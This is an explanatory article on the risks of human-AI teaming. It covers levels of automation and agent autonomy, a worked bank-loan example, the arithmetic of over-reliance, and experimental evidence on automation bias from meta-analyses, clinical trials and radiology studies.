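# Risks of human-AI teaming and measures to reduce them, from decision support to full autonomy

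## How people and AI systems share a task

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system both contribute to one task and depend on each other's work. One example is a radiologist who reads a scan alongside a program that marks suspicious areas. Another is a programmer who hands part of a job to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out several steps towards a goal, such as running code or sending messages. The practice grew out of decision support, in which a system gives information or a recommendation and a person decides. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, trace the history of decision support from the 1970s, when systems collected and presented information for jobs like assigning military housing. In the 2000s designers turned to systems that recommended a decision, and machine learning has since produced systems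 that can also carry the decision out.

Each of these changes took work away from the person but often left them with the same responsibility. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) already described jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Many of the risks of human-AI teaming come from that mismatch. People follow wrong advice, stop paying attention, approve actions without reading them, or lose the skill they would need to step in. Human oversight here means the monitoring, checking, stopping and overriding that organisations still expect of people, though legislators have their own definitions.

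### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether "team" is the right word for a person and an AI working together. According to Cohen and colleagues, current definitions require each to have its own role, their tasks to depend on each other, and both to work towards a common goal.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of AI for military command, gives practical reasons for calling people and AI systems a team. People in teams spread the work when the load rises, bring different skills and make up for one another's weaknesses, and a person working with an AI system could gain in the same way. An engineer who thinks of the system as part of a team also has to design how it communicates and coordinates with people, and how each side keeps track of what the other is doing.

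Opponents of the word "team" worry that it leads people to expect an AI system to act like a human colleague. A colleague on a lending desk speaks up when she sees a mistake and answers for her share of the work. A scoring program does neither, and a loan officer who half expects it to will check less. Cohen and colleagues cite researchers who, for such reasons, want designers to present AI only as a tool, or a "supertool". They reply that these researchers confuse a person's feelings about the system with the way the two produce a result. People say "please" to a machine and afterwards describe it as an object. Whatever they feel, the pair has some degree of what Cohen and colleagues call "teamness" if nobody can split its output into a human part and a machine part.

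People and AI systems that share a task depend on each other, and that dependence is enough to create the risks, whether the system is called a tool or a teammate. Either can mislead a bank officer just as thoroughly. How a bank should describe its software to staff remains an open question of design and training. In *AI as Teammate or Tool*, Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask whether present systems should be called teammates. They reviewed 24 recent works on decision support and found the systems largely passive. Much effort had gone into explanations, but little into adapting to the user or negotiating who has authority over a decision. Their review covers only decision support, so the finding does not extend to agents that plan and act for long stretches without a person's prompting.

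### One loan under five arrangements

How people and machines divide a task matters more than what the arrangement is called, and researchers have been grading these divisions for almost fifty years. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles whose operators shared control with a computer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's own AI agents by risk, traces graduated levels of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

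In the version that later writers usually reproduce, the computer gives no help at level 1. It lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it does so only on request, and at level 9 only if its own rules call for it. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

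Suppose a caterer asks her bank for 20,000 euros to buy a van. Her income drops every winter and recovers every spring. A loan officer is responsible for the application, and the bank can bring AI into his work in five ways.

In the arrangement with the least AI involvement, a model reads a loan applicant's bank statements and credit history and returns a score of 58 out of 100. The loan officer has the whole file, can telephone her about the winter gap in her records, and decides both whether to lend and on what terms. He still practises nearly the whole job, but he gets less practice at weighing the evidence for himself because he sees the score before he opens the first statement.

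The bank may instead have the system recommend a decision, in this case to decline the loan because of irregular income. The officer can still open the file but doesn't have to, and he now decides whether to disagree with the system rather than whether to lend. He practises checking conclusions, which is a different skill from reaching them. He is a human in the loop because the refusal takes effect only when he confirms it. Similarly, at some airports a face-recognition system proposes "match" or "mismatch", and the security officer at the checkpoint approves or vetoes the proposal.

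Under a veto arrangement, the system refuses the loan and sends the letter at five o'clock the next day unless the officer stops it. He sees a queue of pending decisions with a line of explanation for each. He decides only the cases he picks out, and his silence on the rest counts as consent. He gets regular practice at spotting oddities in a list, but only occasionally works through a full file. He is now a human on the loop, someone who watches the system act by itself and can stop it. If he goes home ill, the caterer still gets the letter, whereas with a human in the loop her application would wait for his return.

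If the bank drops the waiting period, the system decides, sends the letter and reports to the officer the next morning. He sees outcomes, perhaps sorted by amount or by reason, and can reopen a case. He now acts only after a decision has taken effect, and how much he can correct depends on the decision. He can reverse a refusal with an apology, but money that has left the bank is hard to get back. He gets practice in deciding cases only from complaints and spot checks.

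Finally, the bank can give the entire job to an AI agent. The agent writes to the caterer for her documents, retrieves her credit record, works out what she can afford, sends the contract and pays out the money. The officer has an activity log and a switch that stops the agent. He makes no decisions about the van loan, though he may set the agent's lending limits, and he no longer practises lending. Because nobody checks the record before the money is paid, an early mistake can go unnoticed. If the agent retrieves the record of another woman with the same name, the loan may be wrong even if every later step is correct.

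### Terms for the failures

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or that the person should have checked. The officer over-relies if he confirms the system's refusal of the caterer's loan without opening the statements, which would have shown him the recovery each spring. He also over-relies if he confirms a correct refusal without checking it, because he is then right only by luck. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right, for instance by granting a loan after the system has correctly found an undeclared debt. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes one way this happens, in which a user sees an otherwise accurate system make a single mistake and stops trusting it.

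Two habits of mind can lead to over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them. An officer with this bias sees the spring recovery in the statements and confirms the refusal anyway. Complacency is reduced checking of a system because it has worked well so far. The complacent officer stopped opening statements in March, after two hundred sound recommendations. Putting the statements on the same screen as the recommendation might help the complacent officer, but it would probably do less for the biased officer, who already looks at them.

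Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For the van loan, the officer would know that the caterer's income fell in January, that this is normal for her trade, and that she will probably be able to pay again by April. He would learn at most that her income fell from a morning list of eighty outcomes. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after AI has taken over part of it. After three years of confirming recommendations, the officer may be unable to judge a caterer's accounts when the system goes down, which is when the bank most needs him to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called contradictions like this the ironies of automation.

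### Why a single level hides the risk

Four of the five loan arrangements fit the ten-level scale fairly well. The recommendation is at level 4, or level 5 if the officer's click sends the letter. The veto is at level 6, the morning report at level 7, and the lending agent somewhere above that, depending on who reads the log. The score doesn't fit, because the scale ranks arrangements by who chooses and who acts, and a score is not a proposed choice. The caterer's application would therefore land near level 1, where the computer gives no help, even though a model has read every document and reduced them all to one figure.

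*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. Under this model, a bank would describe its lending software with four settings instead of a single overall level.

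Two banks may both require an officer to sign every loan but divide the rest of the work differently. At the first, the officer collects the documents, talks to the applicant and calculates what she can repay. Once he has signed, the software prints the contract and transfers the money. At the second, the software collects the documents and does the calculation, and the officer signs based on a summary. Both banks can truthfully say that a person makes the decision, but the second officer will not notice a missing document because he never saw which documents came in. A bank may also have an officer interview the applicant and type in her answers, then let the software decide. The person at the bank who understands the case best then has no say in the decision.

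Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed judging a design first by its effects on the person's performance, and then by the automation's reliability and the severity of its consequences. They reasoned that automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work, so a designer cannot assume that automating one part of a job leaves the rest unchanged.

Some researchers reject levels of automation altogether. According to a National Academies study, they object that the scales have little scientific grounding, fix the division of labour in advance, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The study also cites two defenders, Kaber and Endsley, who reply that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, help researchers predict effects on workload and awareness, and can change during the work. They add that designers have to decide who does what in any case. This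 last point is hard to refute, because a bank's software will have some level of automation even if the bank refuses to choose one.

Changing the level of automation over time creates another difficulty, because the person's role changes with it. In adaptive automation the system sets the level, and in adaptable automation the person does. A bank could program its software to switch from recommendations to the veto arrangement whenever more than 500 applications are waiting, which would move the officer from being in the loop to being on the loop. If the officer controlled the switch, he could prepare for the change, but the National Academies point out that operators are sometimes too busy to change the level themselves.

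### Levels for AI agents

A scale based on decisions is awkward to apply to an AI agent, because the agent's task often has no single central decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and names each of its five levels after the role that remains for the user.

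| Level and user's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request or suggests steps | Direct the whole workflow and approve any suggestion before the agent carries it out |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Edit the plan and the results, and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent takes the lead over long stretches and asks for advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, often without a means of taking over |
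| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve, reject, or supply something missing, such as a password |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with one agent, keeping the same model and tools, and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The difference between neighbouring levels can look small to the user. When the report needs a format, an agent at the consultant level might ask the user what she wants from the report, while an agent at the approver level has already chosen bullet points and asks her to confirm. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts these five levels and calls for more rigorous governance at higher levels.

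On this scale, the loan officer is an observer when the agent lends by itself. The veto arrangement falls between approver and observer, because an approver must agree before a consequential action is taken and an observer cannot change any individual action.

The vocabulary is also easy to misread. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, separates scales that grade the agent's performance from scales that describe the agent's role or the user's role. Morris and colleagues' scale describes the AI's role and puts "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's role and puts "collaborator" below "consultant". A "consultant" agent may therefore be one that contributes only when a person calls on it, or one that runs the whole project and occasionally asks a person for advice.

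Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, which is how well an agent performs on tests. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. It can do far less damage than a more closely supervised agent with access to a bank's payment system, so the level of autonomy by itself is a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do.

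One proposed way to determine an agent's level of autonomy is an assisted evaluation. Testers first run the agent alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. If it falls short, a standby user helps, at first only by approving and rejecting, then by giving advice, and then by doing more. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach the chosen rate. An outside body could use such tests to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or the setting changed. However, the test is somewhat at odds with treating autonomy as separate from capability. An agent that seldom asks for help and fails half its tasks could be rated at a low level, even though it would act alone in daily use.

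An agent's autonomy level also doesn't show how the user carries out their role. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a simple approval first. A safety framework may rate the independent agent as more dangerous, but the risks are similar if the user readily gives approval. For example, if a bank officer clicks "approve" on every payment, an agent documented as level 4 operates at close to level 5 in practice.

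## When a person and an AI together do worse than one alone

A bank that asks a loan officer to confirm every recommendation from an AI system expects him to catch some of the system's mistakes. But he will also overturn some correct recommendations. If he does that often enough, the bank would make fewer mistakes by following the system without him, even though he decides better with its help than alone.

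### The arithmetic of accepting and rejecting advice

Suppose the question has only two answers, such as whether the caterer will repay her loan. Let a be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right. Let c be the share of right advice that the officer accepts, and w the share of wrong advice that he accepts. He can reach the right answer by accepting right advice, which happens in a × c of all cases. He can also reach it by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in (1 − a) × (1 − w) of all cases, because only one other answer remains. His accuracy with the AI is the sum of the two:

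accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

If a system is right 90% of the time (a = 0.90) and an officer accepts 95% of its right advice (c = 0.95) and 70% of its wrong advice (w = 0.70), the first term is 0.855 and the second is 0.03, so his accuracy is 0.885. The system alone would have scored 0.90. Out of 1,000 applications, he corrects 30 of the system's 100 mistakes but rejects 45 of its 900 right answers. If he would score 0.80 without the system, its advice raises his accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, but he is still less accurate than the system alone.

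The officer improves on the AI only if he corrects more errors than he introduces, that is, if (1 − a) × (1 − w) is greater than a × (1 − c). A system that is 90% accurate gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so he must be more than nine times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. In the example he is only six times as likely (30% against 5%). The table gives the largest share of right advice he can overturn without making the pair less accurate than the AI alone.

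| Accuracy of the AI alone | Limit if he catches 30% of its errors | Limit if he catches every error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

An AI that is 99% accurate gets ten of every 1,000 recommendations wrong. An officer who corrects all ten still doesn't improve accuracy if he also overturns ten of the 990 correct recommendations, or about 1% of them.

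The formula gives every mistake the same weight, but a bank would not. The officer in the example makes three new mistakes for every two he corrects, so he is still worth having if the mistakes he corrects cost, on average, more than 1.5 times as much as the ones he makes. When a question has more than two possible answers, the formula overestimates how much he helps, because he can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one. A person's c and w can also change. For example, an officer may well open fewer files once he learns that the system is nearly always right.

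### What the experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples.

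On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a loss conventionally considered small. The loan example has the same pattern, with the officer at 0.80, the pair at 0.885 and the system at 0.90. An organisation can act on this comparison only if it has measured the person and the AI separately, because otherwise it doesn't know which is better.

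Results differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, the pair did better (g = 0.19), but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes much routine filling-in that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer and the person then picked one.

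Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, with the AI 73% accurate in each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, barely better than chance, and 69% with the AI. When classifying photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, participants must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes the AI made per hundred photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, which fits these results.

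In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues sampled, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result is mainly about decision support. The result may also have been going out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI systems, points out that the loss did not appear when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. A reader could have concluded that the loss was disappearing as AI improved.

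The newer evidence does not support that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, using an almost entirely different set of studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), and the pair again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

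Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, can show whether the AI improved the person's performance but not whether the person improved the AI's. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits for people, so the figure of 0.53 may be somewhat too high. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for this analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent built on another company's model found no wrong numbers in its own sample of 30, but no independent person has checked the whole analysis. Its agreement with the 2024 result, which people compiled by hand, is still a reason to trust it.

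Some researchers think the experiments make people look worse than they are. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 review to see what chance participants had to learn. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. They therefore had little way to learn which advice to reject. In the ten studies that did tell participants the outcomes, the human-AI pair slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone (g = 0.12), while in the rest it did worse (g = −0.17). The difference was largest when the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30 with outcomes, −0.31 without).

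Berger and colleagues rightly call the evidence tentative. No study in the set showed outcomes to some participants but not others, so the ten studies may differ from the rest in other ways. The estimate of 0.12 is also compatible with no gain. Even if they are right about learning, many jobs resemble the experiments they criticise. A loan officer finds out after a year or two whether an approved customer repaid, but never whether a rejected applicant would have, so he can go on accepting an AI's wrong refusals for his whole career.

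### Physicians with GPT-4

The best-known result comes from medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with their usual reference sources or with those sources plus GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

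*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the limits of these figures. The confidence interval for the benefit to physicians runs from −4 to 8 percentage points, which rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. The model's lead over physicians with ordinary resources is also uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30 points. The trial used six cases on paper, so no physician could question or examine a patient. Goh and colleagues suggested that access to a more accurate model made so little difference because physicians wrote poor prompts, clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test any explanation.

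If prompting was the problem, a hospital could solve it by changing how the AI is set up as well as by training physicians. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to support collaboration on a diagnosis, so that less depends on how well each physician writes a prompt.

A later trial gave a more favourable result with the same model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, researchers asked 92 physicians what to do next for the patients in five written cases, where often no single answer was right. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that compares the two trials. The review leaves open whether the task, the scoring or the way physicians used the model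 explains the different result. The extra time may have contributed, since a physician who thinks longer about a treatment plan may improve it with or without AI. Either way, the trial is evidence that GPT-4 helped physicians, but it does not establish that physicians with GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone.

In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked across clinical studies that tested clinicians alone, a language model alone, and the two together. They found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. Results are better for narrower work. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support increased the number of cancers that mammography screening detected. Sánchez hypothesizes that the difference arises because a radiologist can check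 a marked spot by looking at it, while a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning.

All of these physicians worked with a model that is now several generations old, so the exact scores in the trial by Goh and colleagues are weak evidence about current models. It was still the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis meeting his criteria that Sánchez found when he searched the literature in July and August 2026. As a rough illustration of what a stronger model would do, if a person goes on accepting 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice while the AI improves from 90% to 99%, the pair's accuracy rises from 88.5% to about 94.4%. The shortfall against the AI alone grows from 1.5 points to more than 4.6. A hospital's physicians could thus improve with every new model while falling further behind what the model does unaided.

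### Testing people and AI together

A developer's accuracy figure gives a buyer only the value of a. To predict results at work, the buyer also needs c and w, which can only come from watching people use the system. Asking users is a poor substitute. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, software developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

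Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) cite that result in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* to support a method they call Joint Activity Testing. Before an organisation deploys an AI system, the people who will use it work through a set of difficult cases with it. The evaluators choose some cases that the AI handles well, some it handles poorly and some it gets badly wrong, and they report the results for each kind separately.

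They tried the method on 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past cases from intensive care and rated, on a scale up to 10, how concerned they were about the patient. A good rating was high for patients who went on to need emergency care and low for those who did not. All participants could see vital signs and laboratory results, and they worked under four conditions:

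- no help from AI
- a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that marked the relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations

Morey and colleagues found that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Participants also mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, which fits with the fall of more than 100%, since a fall that large probably means that their ratings were in the wrong direction.

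The cases that misled the nurses were often easy ones. The algorithm struggled with some patients whom nurses without AI assessed correctly with little trouble, so in principle each could have compensated for the other's errors. Instead, wrong predictions led nurses to misjudge patients they could have assessed correctly alone. Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that participants' judgement collapsed even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, which Morey and colleagues do not attribute to a lack of effort.

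A single average would have hidden most of this. Suppose nine patients in ten receive the best kind of prediction and one in ten the worst, and that nurses without AI do equally well on both groups. If we take the middle of each range, average performance still rises by about 43%. A hospital that looked only at the average would buy the system, even though one patient in ten would be worse off than with no AI.

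The experiment is a limited guide to what would happen on a hospital ward. Most participants were students, the cases were historical, and rating concern is different from deciding to call a doctor. Ten cases also gave participants little time to learn the algorithm's weaknesses, a problem Berger and colleagues see in the field generally. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong prediction can override sound judgement, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice. That depends on how often the algorithm is badly wrong, which the experimenters set themselves.

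A bank could run a similar test on its loan officers and correct for the artificial mix of cases. It might use 200 past applications with known outcomes, half of them with right advice and half with wrong. If officers accept 95 of the right recommendations and 70 of the wrong ones, they decide 125 cases correctly, or 62.5%. That figure doesn't measure their accuracy in daily use, where far less than half of the advice is wrong. But the test also gives c = 0.95 and w = 0.70, and for a system that is right 90% of the time, the formula then gives an expected accuracy of 88.5%. If officers notice how unreliable the system seems in the test and become more suspicious than they would be at work, the test will understate w, and the formula will overestimate how many of the system's errors they would catch at work.

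Very accurate systems are the hardest to test this way. If an AI is 99% accurate, the bank needs to know whether its officers overturn more or less than 1% of correct advice. In a test with 200 correct recommendations, an overturn rate of 0.5% is one case and 1.5% is three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Morey and colleagues concede that joint tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, and require expertise to design. They also warn organisations against simply patching the failures a test reveals, because no set of cases covers everything that will happen in use and a patch can introduce new weaknesses. They would rather evaluators test whether the people working with a system can recognise an unexpected failure and recover from it.

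## Why people follow wrong advice

Wrong predictions misled the nurses in the experiment by Morey and colleagues, and lack of skill does not explain why. The way advice changes the task may explain it.

### From advice to error

Suppose a bank's system wrongly recommends declining a caterer's loan because her income is irregular. The loan officer reads the recommendation before he opens her file, so he starts from the system's answer instead of her accounts. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar change in medicine. Physicians typically ask a colleague for advice after looking at a case themselves, whereas decision support can show them a diagnosis from the start.

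The recommendation also affects what he looks for. He wants to check for irregular income, so he opens the January statement and finds a steep fall. He may stop before he reaches April, when her income recovers. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first figure or conclusion, and confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that both biases affected the physicians they studied, but they did not observe how the physicians searched.

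People have a reason to accept an AI system's advice unchecked when checking takes time and accepting takes one click. Suppose a loan officer needs 20 minutes to check the system's advice on an application fully, and such checks expose half of its mistakes. If the system is right 90% of the time, he must check 20 applications, on average, to find one mistake, or nearly seven hours' work. If it is right 99% of the time, he must check 200, or about 67 hours' work. The bank may still want the checks, because a single bad loan of 20,000 euros can cost it more than the officer's wages for those hours. But the officer has to spend the time and doesn't bear the loss, so he has less reason to check than the bank would like.

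When an automated aid has been accurate in the past, accepting its advice seems reasonable, and often is. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe earlier studies in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. Depending on the study, 21% to 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked every reading needed to verify it, and people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip checks.

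A minority checked everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues conclude from their experiments that people can make this error in three ways. Some check too little, some find the contrary evidence but decide to believe the aid anyway, and some bring the evidence up on the screen without taking it in. A loan officer, for example, could scroll through the April statement without noticing the recovery.

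The form of the advice may matter too. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on an aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something didn't fit. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. However, Manzey and colleagues compared three aids, ranging from one that only diagnosed a fault to one that would also carry out the repair, and found similar automation bias with all three, so a bank may not be safer using a score instead of a recommendation.

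### Commission and omission errors

An officer makes a commission error when he follows a wrong recommendation, such as the one to refuse the caterer. He makes an omission error when he misses a problem, such as a forged bank statement, because the system did not flag it.

The distinction comes from flight-simulation research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this group that the aid could fail, but that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid was correct 88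 times, missed an event six times and gave a false instruction six times.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six false instructions (about 65%), although the instrument that contradicted each one was on the same screen. They thought the aid gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, less than the true 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain this. Tracking the target required constant attention, which may have made them reluctant to even glance at the gauges.

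The students who made the most errors tended to believe that the aid improved their accuracy and that it had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments. The aid did improve accuracy for the group as a whole. Aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for unaided students. This overall gain combines about 11 more correct responses when the aid was correct with about six fewer when it was silent or wrong.

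Skitka found no significant difference in either kind of error between 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The second student in each pair had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch instruments, so the result may not apply to a partner whose only job is to check. The setup resembles a bank where a colleague countersigns loans between her own cases.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds of error in medicine. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed drugs for nine simulated patients, with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. In simple cases, correct alerts reduced omission errors by 38.3% compared with no alerts, and incorrect alerts increased them by 33.3%. The students accepted false alerts 65.8% of the time in simple cases and 51.7% of the time in complex ones, so mental overload cannot fully explain why they followed wrong advice.

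### Wrong suggestions in radiology

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on commission errors with AI. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious each one looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

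| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results imply that w, the share of wrong advice accepted, is at most about 0.80 for inexperienced readers and 0.55 for very experienced ones. The true values may be lower because BI-RADS has more than two categories.

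As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The high error rate could have biased the result in either direction. It gave attentive readers more chances to become suspicious, so they might follow a wrong suggestion even more readily from a system that seldom errs. The experiment also had no unaided readings, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones.

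*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study that did include unaided readings. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features as suspected aneurysms. On the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Nine readers are too few to establish that experience makes people immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were also misled.

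Figures from ordinary practice are scarcer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. That acceptance rate is well below those in most of the experiments, perhaps because clinicians with real patients have more information and face more serious consequences if they are wrong. A hospital that reads thousands of electrocardiograms a year would still accept many wrong diagnoses at that rate.

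### When the AI misses a cancer

Long experience protected people much less when an AI system failed to flag something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

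The readers' eyes also paused on the images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in how often the eyes paused seems too small to explain a fall of almost half in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the system had not marked it, which would be closer to the discounting of evidence that Manzey and colleagues describe.

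False marks did not cause similar harm. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, median specificity (the share of healthy cases a reader clears) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly flagged for recall without AI. Only two did so with AI, even though it had placed three marks on the image. The low suspicion scores on those marks (35, 35 and 10 out of 100) may have reassured the readers.

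Both changes mean that readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Every reader did the unaided round first, so a general shift towards recalling fewer women could explain part of the result. The test set also contained far more missed cancers than a screening programme would, and the readers had little previous experience with AI. More experience might not have helped. In an editorial on the study, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

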